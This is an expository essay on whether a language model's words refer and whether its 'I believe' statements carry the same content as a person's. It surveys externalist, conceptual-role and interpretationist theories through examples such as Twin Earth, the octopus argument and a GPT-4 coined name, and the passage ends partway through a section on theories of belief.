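# Whether an AI system's statements about its beliefs carry the same content as human ones

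## What it takes for two statements to have the same content

A geography teacher may tell a class, "I believe that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake", and a chatbot may print the same sentence in answer to a pupil. The teacher's sentence informs the class about the lake and about the teacher's own mind. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, and philosophers and linguists disagree over whether its sentence does either of these things. Some think the chatbot's words have meaning only for its readers. Others think its sentence is about the lake just as the teacher's is, and some think that the chatbot believes what it says. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to assumptions about meaning and belief that researchers often leave unstated,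 and that determine which evidence each side accepts as relevant.

### Content, reference and attitude

The content of a statement is what it represents as being the case, as distinct from the words used to express it. "Le lac Baïkal est le lac le plus profond" has the same content as its English translation, "Lake Baikal is the deepest lake." Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for, so "Lake Baikal" refers to one particular lake. A statement's truth conditions are how the world must be for it to be true. The statement about Lake Baikal is true only if no other lake is as deep.

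Two statements can refer to the same things and still differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows an example from the logician W. V. Quine. Suppose that every animal with a heart has a kidney, and every animal with a kidney has a heart. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney" then apply to exactly the same animals, yet someone can be sure that all animals with hearts have hearts and have no opinion about whether they have kidneys. Statements with the same truth conditions can also differ in content. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true in every possible situation, but a child can believe the first without having heard of the second. On the standard view, a true statement and a false one must differ in content, because two people who take the world to be exactly the same way are either both right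 or both wrong.

An attitude is a state such as believing, doubting or wanting, directed at a content. If a teacher believes that Baikal is the deepest lake and a pupil doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same content.

The remaining term is metasemantics, the theory of what makes a word or a mental state have the meaning it has. The encyclopedia compares it to an anthropologist explaining what makes certain table manners the manners of a community, as distinct from describing those manners. The parties to the present dispute agree on what "Lake Baikal" means in English but disagree about what it takes for a particular speaker, or a program, to use the name with that meaning.

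### Four questions about one sentence

Comparing the teacher's sentence with the chatbot's raises four questions, and two speakers can agree on one of them while differing on another.

One test of whether two statements have the same content is whether their names and predicates refer to the same things. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. If one person knows only that an elm is a large deciduous tree, and another knows only that a beech is, they will draw matching conclusions about different trees.

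Whether two statements have the same content also depends on the part their words play in inference. Suppose one reporter talks about Clark Kent and another about Superman. They are talking about the same man, but only the second would conclude that he can stop a train.

A hydrologist who says "I believe it's Lake Baikal" may be voicing a settled view, while a quiz contestant with four seconds left uses the same words for a hunch. They mean the same lake and would accept the same implications about it, but "believe" describes a different state of mind in each case. The gap could be wider between a person and a chatbot. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that philosophically loaded words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" can lead people to see these systems as more human than they are. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states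 a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing, whether or not it really believes.

The last word to consider is "I". Perry (1977), in *Frege on Demonstratives*, observes that anyone who understands the word knows one rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking. If two soldiers both say "I am wounded", the same rule applies to both, but one may be right and the other wrong, so the contents of their statements differ. The rule is easy to apply to people, but a company may run one trained model on many machines and in many conversations at once, and it is not obvious which of these things is the speaker. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects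 that this account covers only the mechanics of the exchange and leaves out experience. Another candidate for the speaker is the character that the model simulates. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that several models may be involved in producing one character in a single conversation, and that the character therefore doesn't correspond to any single thing with a mind. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, respond to him by defending as plausible the view that such characters do have minds.

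### Meaning from outside the speaker

Putnam's example of the trees suggests that what a word refers to can depend on more than what the speaker knows. In his best-known argument for this, he imagines a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its seas and lakes is not H₂O but a substance with a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", it quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures nobody can tell it apart from H₂O.

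Putnam then sets the date back to 1750, before chemists on either planet could have discovered the difference. An ordinary man called Oscar lives on Earth, and a duplicate Oscar with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue lives on Twin Earth. The Earth Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and his duplicate's applies to XYZ, although neither man could say so. According to Putnam, someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that it holds the same liquid as most of what his community calls "water", and finding out whether it is the same liquid may take an indefinite amount of science. So nothing in either man's head determines which liquid his word applies to. Twin Earth presumably has its own Lake Baikal as well, and when the geography teacher's duplicate calls it the deepest lake, she is talking about that lake and not the one in our Siberia.

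In Putnam's case the difference in content comes from the physical surroundings. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gets a similar result from the social surroundings alone. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. He gives up the false belief when his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man with the same physical history, pains and words in his head up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, but living in a community where physicians and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. In this community his word does not mean arthritis, so he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and what he does believe may well be true. The contents of his attitudes therefore differ between the two cases, even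 though his inner history is the same.

The patient accepts his doctor's correction because he was using the word in its ordinary sense all along and had misunderstood that sense. Using a word to mean whatever other speakers, or experts, mean by it is called deference. Externalism is the wider view that meaning depends partly on a speaker's history, surroundings and community. Burge takes externalism further than Putnam, whose slogan was that meanings are not in the head. A review of Burge's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits him with showing that outside facts also help determine which thoughts a person has.

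Both accounts have been challenged. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on the assumption that kinds such as water have fixed essences, which its author thinks scientific classification does not support. McKinsey denies that the arthritis case shows that attitudes in general depend on the community. Both objections concern general words, but "Lake Baikal" is a proper name. For names, externalists can use Saul Kripke's argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, that causes and history outside the speaker partly determine whom or what a name refers to. For example, a pupil who knows only the name "Baikal" can still ask where Baikal is.

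### Meaning from a place in thought

Conceptual-role theories define the meaning of a representation as its role in the agent's cognitive life, for instance in perception, thought and decision-making (Block 1998, *Semantics, conceptual role*). The role includes what a thought would have led to in other circumstances as well as what it does lead to. In a simplified example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to have the concept of a vixen is to be prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen, and that a vixen is a mammal. The theory suits logical words best. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, a symbol picks out "and" if accepting P and Q leads to accepting the compound, and accepting the compound leads to accepting each of them. For the Baikal sentence, the relevant dispositions would include concluding that Lake Tanganyika is shallower, and withdrawing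 the claim if a survey found a deeper lake.

*Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* calls the two traditions the "Old Testament" story, in which meaning depends on an expression's relation to things in the world, and the "New Testament" story, in which it depends on the expression's role in a language. If role covers only what happens inside a speaker, the two Oscars mean the same thing by their words on the New Testament story, because their inner roles match perfectly, but different things on the Old Testament story. Gilbert Harman, quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, however, counts relations to things in the world as part of the role. Others split meaning into two factors, an inner role and a reference. Block (1997) treats this version separately in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*.

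On a role theory, if every inference counts towards a word's meaning, then any change in a person's beliefs could change the meaning of all their words, and a child and a scientist who studies lakes never mean quite the same thing by "lake". Role theorists usually respond by counting only some inferences, or by requiring only that meanings be similar. Anyone who uses a role theory to compare a chatbot with a person has to choose one of these responses, and should apply the same standard when comparing two people.

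An externalist will therefore ask how the chatbot acquired the name "Lake Baikal" and whether that route connects it to the lake. A role theorist will ask what the chatbot concludes from the sentence. Both have to look at how the chatbot acquired its words.

### How a language model acquires its words

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers, with adjustable numerical weights on the connections between them. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that it revises from layer to layer based on the surrounding tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, which experimenters can read and alter. In pre-training, developers feed the network text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. At each point the network assigns a probability to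 every possible next token given the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which will continue "To be or not to" with "be", and "I believe that" in the manner of whoever seems to be writing. Millière and Buckner (2024) remark in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this training gives the model no intrinsic preference for truth.

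Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of prompts with good responses, which teach it the conventions of conversation. In a common method, people then rank alternative responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its scores to adjust the first model's weights again. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model adapts to a conversation only because its input includes the conversation so far. An assistant's "I believe" therefore has at least two sources, the millions of people who wrote those words in the training text and the raters who preferred one way of answering to another. This history alone does not show that the model merely predicts words. Millière and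 Buckner call the inference from one to the other the redescription fallacy, and compare it to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it consists of hammers and strings.

### Reading a self-report, and testing one

A self-report is a system's statement about its own beliefs or other internal states. Suppose a chatbot tells a pregnant user, "I believe this medicine is safe." She will probably take this as she would take it from a doctor, as a stable opinion about this medicine from someone who would repeat it tomorrow. If "believe" refers to a state that disappears when she rewords the question, she has learned much less than she thinks. If "I" refers to something that exists for only one conversation, the statement doesn't commit the chatbot to the same answer in the next one. In either case, the statement may describe the chatbot's state accurately and still mislead a user who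 assumes it means what it would mean from a human, so anyone checking self-reports has to know what they mean before judging whether they are true.

Some experimenters question a model repeatedly, vary the wording and ask what follows from its answers. This gives evidence about the role of the model's words and about whether anything as stable as a belief lies behind them. Others train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's activations, and then change the activations to see whether the answers change too. This gets closer to the state that "believe" might name. Still others create a known internal state and check whether the model reports it, which is the most direct test of whether a self-report has the right cause. Comparisons of how people and models sort and relate words give evidence about the role of those words. Comparisons between different models' internal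 arrangements of concepts do too, though some researchers hope to use them to learn about a shared world.

Reference is harder to establish with any of these methods. The two Oscars would give the same answers to every question, and brain scans would show no difference between them, yet they refer to different liquids. An experiment on a model's outputs or activations is evidence about reference only when combined with a theory of what connects a word or an internal state to its object, and with facts about where the training text came from. Experiments alone also don't settle what "I" refers to. Engineers can describe which weights, machines and stored conversations produced a reply, but it takes a further argument to show that one of these, or the character they produce, counts as the speaker.

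## Arguments over whether a model's words refer

### What text alone can teach

In pre-training, a language model gets text and nothing else. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no model could learn meaning in this way. They used "form" for the marks on the page and the patterns these make. By meaning, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain, they had in mind a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

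1. A language model learns from form alone.
2. What people mean by their words concerns things outside the text, and form does not reveal which things.
3. So a language model cannot learn what people mean by their words.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) retells a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. This skill doesn't help the octopus work out which object is a coconut. It knows which other words tend to occur near "coconut", but it has never encountered the things those words stand for either.

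The premise about what form reveals is too strong if it covers every aspect of meaning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that statistical analysis often uncovers variables that nobody recorded in the data. In early systems that represented each word as a list of numbers, "man" stood in roughly the same relation to "woman" as "king" did to "queen", although nobody had labelled these words as masculine or feminine. Researchers have since trained probes that use the activations of BERT, an early language model, to identify parts of speech and whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A follower of Bender and Koller can accept all this and still object that relations among words are not relations to things. A model might encode everything that distinguishes "queen" from "king" in English text and have no information about which women are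 queens.

The octopus story supports the conclusion that the octopus doesn't know which things are coconuts. Concluding that its word "coconut" does not refer to coconuts requires a further argument, because Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and his word "elm" still referred to elms.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words a model produces refer, leaving aside what the model has learned. They compare two copies of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants at a picnic trace one in the sand by chance, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the other as a text message. Only Luke has said anything, and his claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

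Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short sentence crediting him with the proof. Everything of substance that Luke believes about Peano fits Gödel instead, and he has no means of telling the two men apart. Yet his message is false, which it would not be if "Peano" in his message referred to whoever proved the theorem. Perhaps Luke at least knows that Peano went by the name "Peano" in his lifetime? Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting a point of Kripke's, suppose that even this is wrong, and that contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel". Luke would still be talking about Peano. What connects his word to the man is a chain of use in his community that leads back to him. This gives them an answer to the argument from form:

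1. A name can refer to someone about whom the speaker knows next to nothing, if the speaker belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to that person.
2. The text that a model learns from has this kind of history, whether or not the model has any access to it.
3. So if a model belongs to the community, "Peano" in its output refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion depends on models belonging to our speech community, and they do not claim to have a decisive argument that models do. Their evidence is that systems such as ChatGPT interact with people in linguistically ordinary ways. Models are also well placed to learn connections between words, so they may be able to meet a requirement that members of the community draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen also accept a reviewer's suggestion that a model trained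 on such varied text may belong to many communities at once. This could make the reference of some of its words indeterminate, though they think people's words have the same problem on a smaller scale.

In the final thought experiment, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and one day he writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would say that he has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. This is good evidence that someone can refer to things without direct contact with them. But Izzy has a human brain, and a reader who thinks he wants to get out has already credited him with desires and intentions, so the case doesn't show that a system without desires or intentions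 could refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen discuss whether referring to something requires an intention. Luke's case shows that a speaker need not intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs. They find it more plausible that a speaker must implicitly intend to use a name in line with its history in the community. A child can meet this condition without being able to explain what reference is, but ants cannot. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can meet it.

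### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that it cannot. Their argument is also short:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

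Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the premise about intentions with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention has determined which kind of bat her sentence is about, even though no listener could reasonably have guessed it. If Sita instead knew only that the thing was one kind of bat or the other, it would be very odd for her to say the sentence at all.

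Other words raise the same difficulty. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" leaves open who was wearing the glasses and whose they were. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. In each case the speaker's intention seems to determine the meaning, and without an intention nothing would determine it.

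Some words are neither ambiguous nor sensitive to context, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and the same marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions a speaker is following. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about the storage space at the back of a car. Sita's intentions determine which variety of English she is speaking, but she cannot mean whatever she likes. Among Canadians in Toronto, she cannot use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand her.

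Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the attitudes can be implicit, so Sita doesn't need to think about conventions. She has a separate concept for each meaning of "bat", and her intention to talk about the mammal consists in a thought containing the mammal concept leading her to speak.

They give several reasons to deny that anything inside a model plays this part. A model's tokens are common strings of characters, which need not be words or meaningful parts of words. The string "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can learn from images, brain scans or protein sequences, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Training also rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go with which.

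The claim about "bat" is the weakest of these. It is true of the network's starting vector for the word, but Grindrod explains that the network then revises that vector to fit the surrounding words. After a few layers, "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The probes that read grammatical categories from BERT also suggest that a network can recover much of what preparing its input obscures.

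Hattiangadi and Schoubye's fallback argument is that any set of vectors is open to many interpretations. Even if a model has two vectors for "bat", nothing inside it makes one of them about mammals. But the pattern of activity in Sita's brain, considered in isolation, is also open to many interpretations. They assume that her concepts have contents, so to keep the contrast with the model, they need an account of where those contents come from that fits Sita but not the model. Having seen bats might explain the content of her concept of them, but for Peano she depends on other people's words, as the model does.

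Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn from a chatbot's outputs even if those outputs are meaningless, because readers supply what they call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false, and she learns that some mammals can fly. A pupil could likewise learn about Lake Baikal from a chatbot's sentence, even if its only content is what she has given it.

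### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not reject externalism, and they agree with Mandelkern and Linzen that Luke refers to Peano without knowing anything true about him. The two pairs disagree about what it takes to borrow a name. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a person can easily defer in this way. On their account, Luke gained a concept of Peano by reading the sentence, he can combine it with his other concepts, and it explains why he later writes the name. They say that a model has no such concept.

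The philosopher Steffen Koch has tried to keep Kripke's theory while weakening its requirement about speakers' intentions. According to Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Koch considers two readings of this requirement. The first, which he rejects, requires an explicit intention, each time someone uses a name, to use it exactly as the previous speaker did. The second requires only that the user have no intention to use the name differently. A model can meet the second requirement by having no intentions.

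Green replies that Koch has missed an option in between, an explicit or implicit intention to follow earlier usage. He imagines asking a woman who has mentioned Barack Obama several times whether she meant anyone in particular. If she said she'd had no intention of referring to anyone, we would doubt that she had been talking about the former president, yet she meets Koch's weaker condition. I find the example persuasive about people, whom we expect to have some such intention. It is less clear that the example counts against a model's words referring, since we might doubt the woman because we wonder what else she was doing.

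Green's own argument does not rely on reference-borrowing. He starts from what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a certain language, in line with its grammar. Green can perform one by uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to the fact that it consists of a noun and a verb. "Mbwa" still refers to dogs when he does so. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would contain no words. Since there is strong evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar, he concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their usual linguistic meaning. The argument applies to words such as "every" and "not" as well as names.

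Green's argument has two weak points. The word "bat" has two usual meanings, and the argument doesn't determine which one the word has in a model's sentence. Green also intends to speak Swahili when he utters his Swahili sentence, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that this intention gives his words their meaning.

Grindrod thinks much of the debate has applied the wrong kind of theory, because philosophers have asked whether models meet the conditions for having meaningful mental states rather than whether they use words meaningfully. Speakers' intentions may have been necessary to set up a convention, but that doesn't mean everyone who later follows it must have them too. He tries out two theories of language on this basis.

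One argument that a model's words refer draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans held that each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes a shared body of information about the bearer, some of which may be false. Producers in the practice deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information. Consumers only take it in and pass it on, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They can answer questions about a name's bearer, rephrase the answers and expand on them, so they have evidently stored the information.

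Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to deal with names and words that have several meanings. Grindrod drops this requirement. Following a proposal by the philosopher Eliot Michaelson, he suggests that what comes later in a conversation might determine what a word referred to. A chatbot's "bat" would then be about the mammal if the next paragraph dealt with echolocation. Sita's case is a problem for this proposal. Her listeners go on to talk about sports equipment, so her word would seem to refer to that and her statement would be true, but most people supposedly judge it false.

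The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, compares words to biological traits, which survive because of what they do. Speakers keep producing a word, and hearers keep responding to it in a certain way, because this benefits both. A word's meaning on a given occasion depends on this history and requires no accompanying mental state. Grindrod uses this theory to distinguish the ants from the model. The history of the word "Peano" played no part in why the ants left that trail, but it is a large part of why a model prints the name, because training made the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use it.

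Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and make reference depend on causes alone. On their proposal, a name in a system's output can refer to the dominant source of the information the system received with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source for that name, a chatbot that told a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. They assume that every use of the name has the same vector, which is again true only at the start of the network. But their objection shows that a theory of this kind needs a way to tell one use of a name from another.

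Whether a model's words refer might also depend on the system's purpose. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that externalism allows the words of chatbots to refer, but not those of bare language models. On the theory he applied, a system can represent only what its function concerns, and a bare language model's function concerns only which words follow which. A chatbot that advises patients has a function that concerns their bodies, and it fails if it calls a dangerous rash harmless. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière similarly argue that a model can gain a function concerned with the world when people rate its answers for truth.

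Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words have meaning, when pre-training produces most of the abilities that impress us. This objection isn't decisive, because a small change in something's purpose can matter a great deal. A pencil mark on a door frame becomes a record of a child's height when her parents start using it as one, even though the mark itself stays the same. Grindrod also notes that Butlin has since modified his view.

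### Meaning from a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill answer Bender and Koller by denying that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although the phrase could not refer to anything. They can also imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent, though they did not learn the word from such examples. On a conceptual-role theory, people recognise all of these as stamps because they connect the concept of a stamp with those of payment, letters and delivery.

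Whether a model has acquired such connections is then an empirical question, and the fact that it learned from text does not settle it. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text is a promising source because human concepts produced it. Astronomers could similarly build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity caused that movement. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often leaves a correctly shaped space for a zinc ion, although its training data never included one. They think that a model has the intention to express whatever its internal states mean, because its output comes from those structured states.

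Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of "and". A model might follow both of the inference rules that give the word its meaning on a role theory. But an electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, and nobody thinks it joins two claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if the things being joined are already statements, and they deny that a model has any. A role theorist can answer that no word gets its meaning from two rules alone, and that a circuit has nothing like the rest of a model's connections. A critic could then repeat the objection for the whole network, arguing that the same structure might fit some other subject matter.

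Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, which suits "justice" better than a name like "Peano". If only inferences counted, the role of "Peano" in Luke's thinking would fit Gödel, and his message would be true. Anyone who judges the message false must also appeal to the history of the name. Not all theories that place meaning inside the speaker favour the model, either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Noam Chomsky, perhaps the best-known defender of such a view, traces word meanings to a private language constrained by an innate human faculty.

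### A name the model has just coined

A history of use explains how a model could refer to Peano or Lake Baikal, but not how it could refer to something by a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald raise this problem after defending what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models resemble libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own.

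On this view, a model's words can have meaning only derivatively, as the words on a photocopy do. If a faulty photocopier accidentally copies a page from a biography of Shakespeare, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. Models also produce sentences that nobody has written, so Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the name comes from earlier text and the program reliably preserves the original sentence's structure.

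Grammatical structure isn't always enough to give a new sentence meaning. A program that replaces words with others of the same grammatical type can produce grammatical nonsense such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that a new sentence has derivative meaning if the process that produces it is sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. Language models seem to meet this condition, since they mostly print intelligible text and would presumably print gibberish if trained on gibberish.

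Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute this with another imaginary language, English\*, which has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English\* text would end up with the same weights and produce the same sentences, so they conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But an externalist should expect this result. The two models would be like the two Oscars on Earth and Twin Earth, who are the same inside but refer to different things because of where their words came from.

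To test the limits of derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It chose "Marion Starlight". Its clues described someone who wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate (the French commoners), served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. Plausibly, nobody had ever called him that before, in which case the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

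In a second example, the model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes it using those names. The picture itself did not exist before the model produced it. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to be able to do this, but they assume it for the sake of argument and do not demonstrate it.

A defender of bibliotechnism has to find some person whose intentions give the new name its reference, and they consider four candidates:

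- The people who gave feedback in training might supply it. But models seem able to coin names of this kind without such feedback.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to have meaning, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be strange if only the chatbot's names referred.
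- The user might intend the name to refer to whoever fits the clues. But a program that generates prompts at random could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- The reader might supply it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, though it has trouble explaining why the same words would mean nothing if the wind had written them in the sand.

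The example is also a problem for Grindrod's view that models only consume names and never produce them, because introducing a new name involves more than consuming an existing practice. Grindrod could deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that a bibliotechnist could do the same, but would then have to treat some apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

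Lederman and Mahowald's preferred explanation is that the model intends the coined name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. For example, a desire for coffee explains a woman's trip to a café far more simply than the biology of her cells could, whereas gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to fall would. On this theory, what Chalmers calls a quasi-belief is a belief. Lederman and Mahowald don't try to prove interpretationism, but they say that anyone who gives it some credence should take a coined name as some evidence that models have intentions.

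The strength of the evidence depends on what the model would say next. The clues do not fit Robespierre perfectly. The best-known pamphlet for the third estate was by the Abbé Sieyès, who died in old age. Louis de Saint-Just also served on the committee and was guillotined in Thermidor. If the model intended Robespierre, it should give Arras as Marion Starlight's birthplace, and do so again if someone restarts the conversation from the same point. If it sometimes gave Decize, where Saint-Just was born, it would be hard to argue that it had one man in mind. Lederman and Mahowald agree that it would take much more work to establish how reliable the behaviour is.

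### The teacher's lake and the chatbot's

"Lake Baikal" is an easier case for reference than "Marion Starlight", because it has a long history of use. It is also easier than "bat", because "Lake" removes the ambiguity of "Baikal", which alone can also refer to a Russian soft drink or a make of shotgun. To deny that the chatbot's name refers to the lake, Hattiangadi and Schoubye must therefore rely on their general claim that a speaker needs intentions to latch on to the conventions of a language.

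The geography teacher has probably never been to Siberia. Evans would call her a consumer of the name "Lake Baikal", and on Grindrod's account the chatbot is one too, so both refer to the same lake in the same kind of way. Millikan's theory and Koch's weaker version of Kripke's give the same result. Mandelkern and Linzen would agree if the chatbot belongs to our speech community. A bibliotechnist would also say that the lake is the same, but that the chatbot's sentence has its content only in the way a photocopy of the teacher's notes would. On Butlin's 2021 view, a base model's "Lake Baikal" would not refer to the lake, but a chatbot built to teach geography might have a function that connects it to lakes.

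On a conceptual-role theory, whether a chatbot and a person mean the same thing by a word is a matter of degree. A teacher and a chatbot both connect the name "Lake Baikal" with Siberia, fresh water and great depth, but the teacher also knows what it is like to stand beside a lake. How much this difference matters depends on how similar the name's two roles must be for it to have the same content.

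These theories disagree about whether a chatbot's use of a name refers, but even those most favourable to the chatbot do not explain the "I believe" at the start of its sentence. A chatbot can inherit the reference of "Lake Baikal" from earlier speakers, but it does not acquire a belief just because they wrote "I believe".

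## Arguments over what a model's "I believe" says

Suppose a chatbot's words do refer, so that "Lake Baikal" names the same lake when the chatbot uses it as when a geography teacher does. The sentence "I believe that Lake Baikal is the deepest lake" also contains "I" and "believe", so it is true only if whatever "I" refers to is in the state that "believe" names. Its truth doesn't depend on how deep the lake is. If surveyors found a deeper lake tomorrow and the teacher hadn't heard, she would still believe that Baikal was the deepest.

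### Three theories of belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is common to think of beliefs as things that the mind in some sense contains. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this view, in which believing something means having an internal state that represents it and has the effects we ordinarily expect of a belief. On this account, something in the teacher's head represents Baikal as the deepest lake, and leads her to conclude that Lake Tanganyika is shallower and to write "Baikal" when she wants to win a quiz.

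A chatbot's "I believe" could be true in this sense, because the theory doesn't require a brain. But a network that learns to continue text has to represent what writers think as well as what is true. If one of its internal states occurs whenever the writer seems to think Baikal is the deepest lake, even when the writer is a character in a novel, that state is not the chatbot's own belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed criteria for distinguishing a model's own beliefs from its representations of what writers think, and experimenters can apply them to a model's activations.

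A second theory identifies a belief with a pattern of dispositions. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and feel in certain ways, whatever is going on in their brain. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. Having the belief is just having this pattern, so an alien with a completely different internal structure could have it too.

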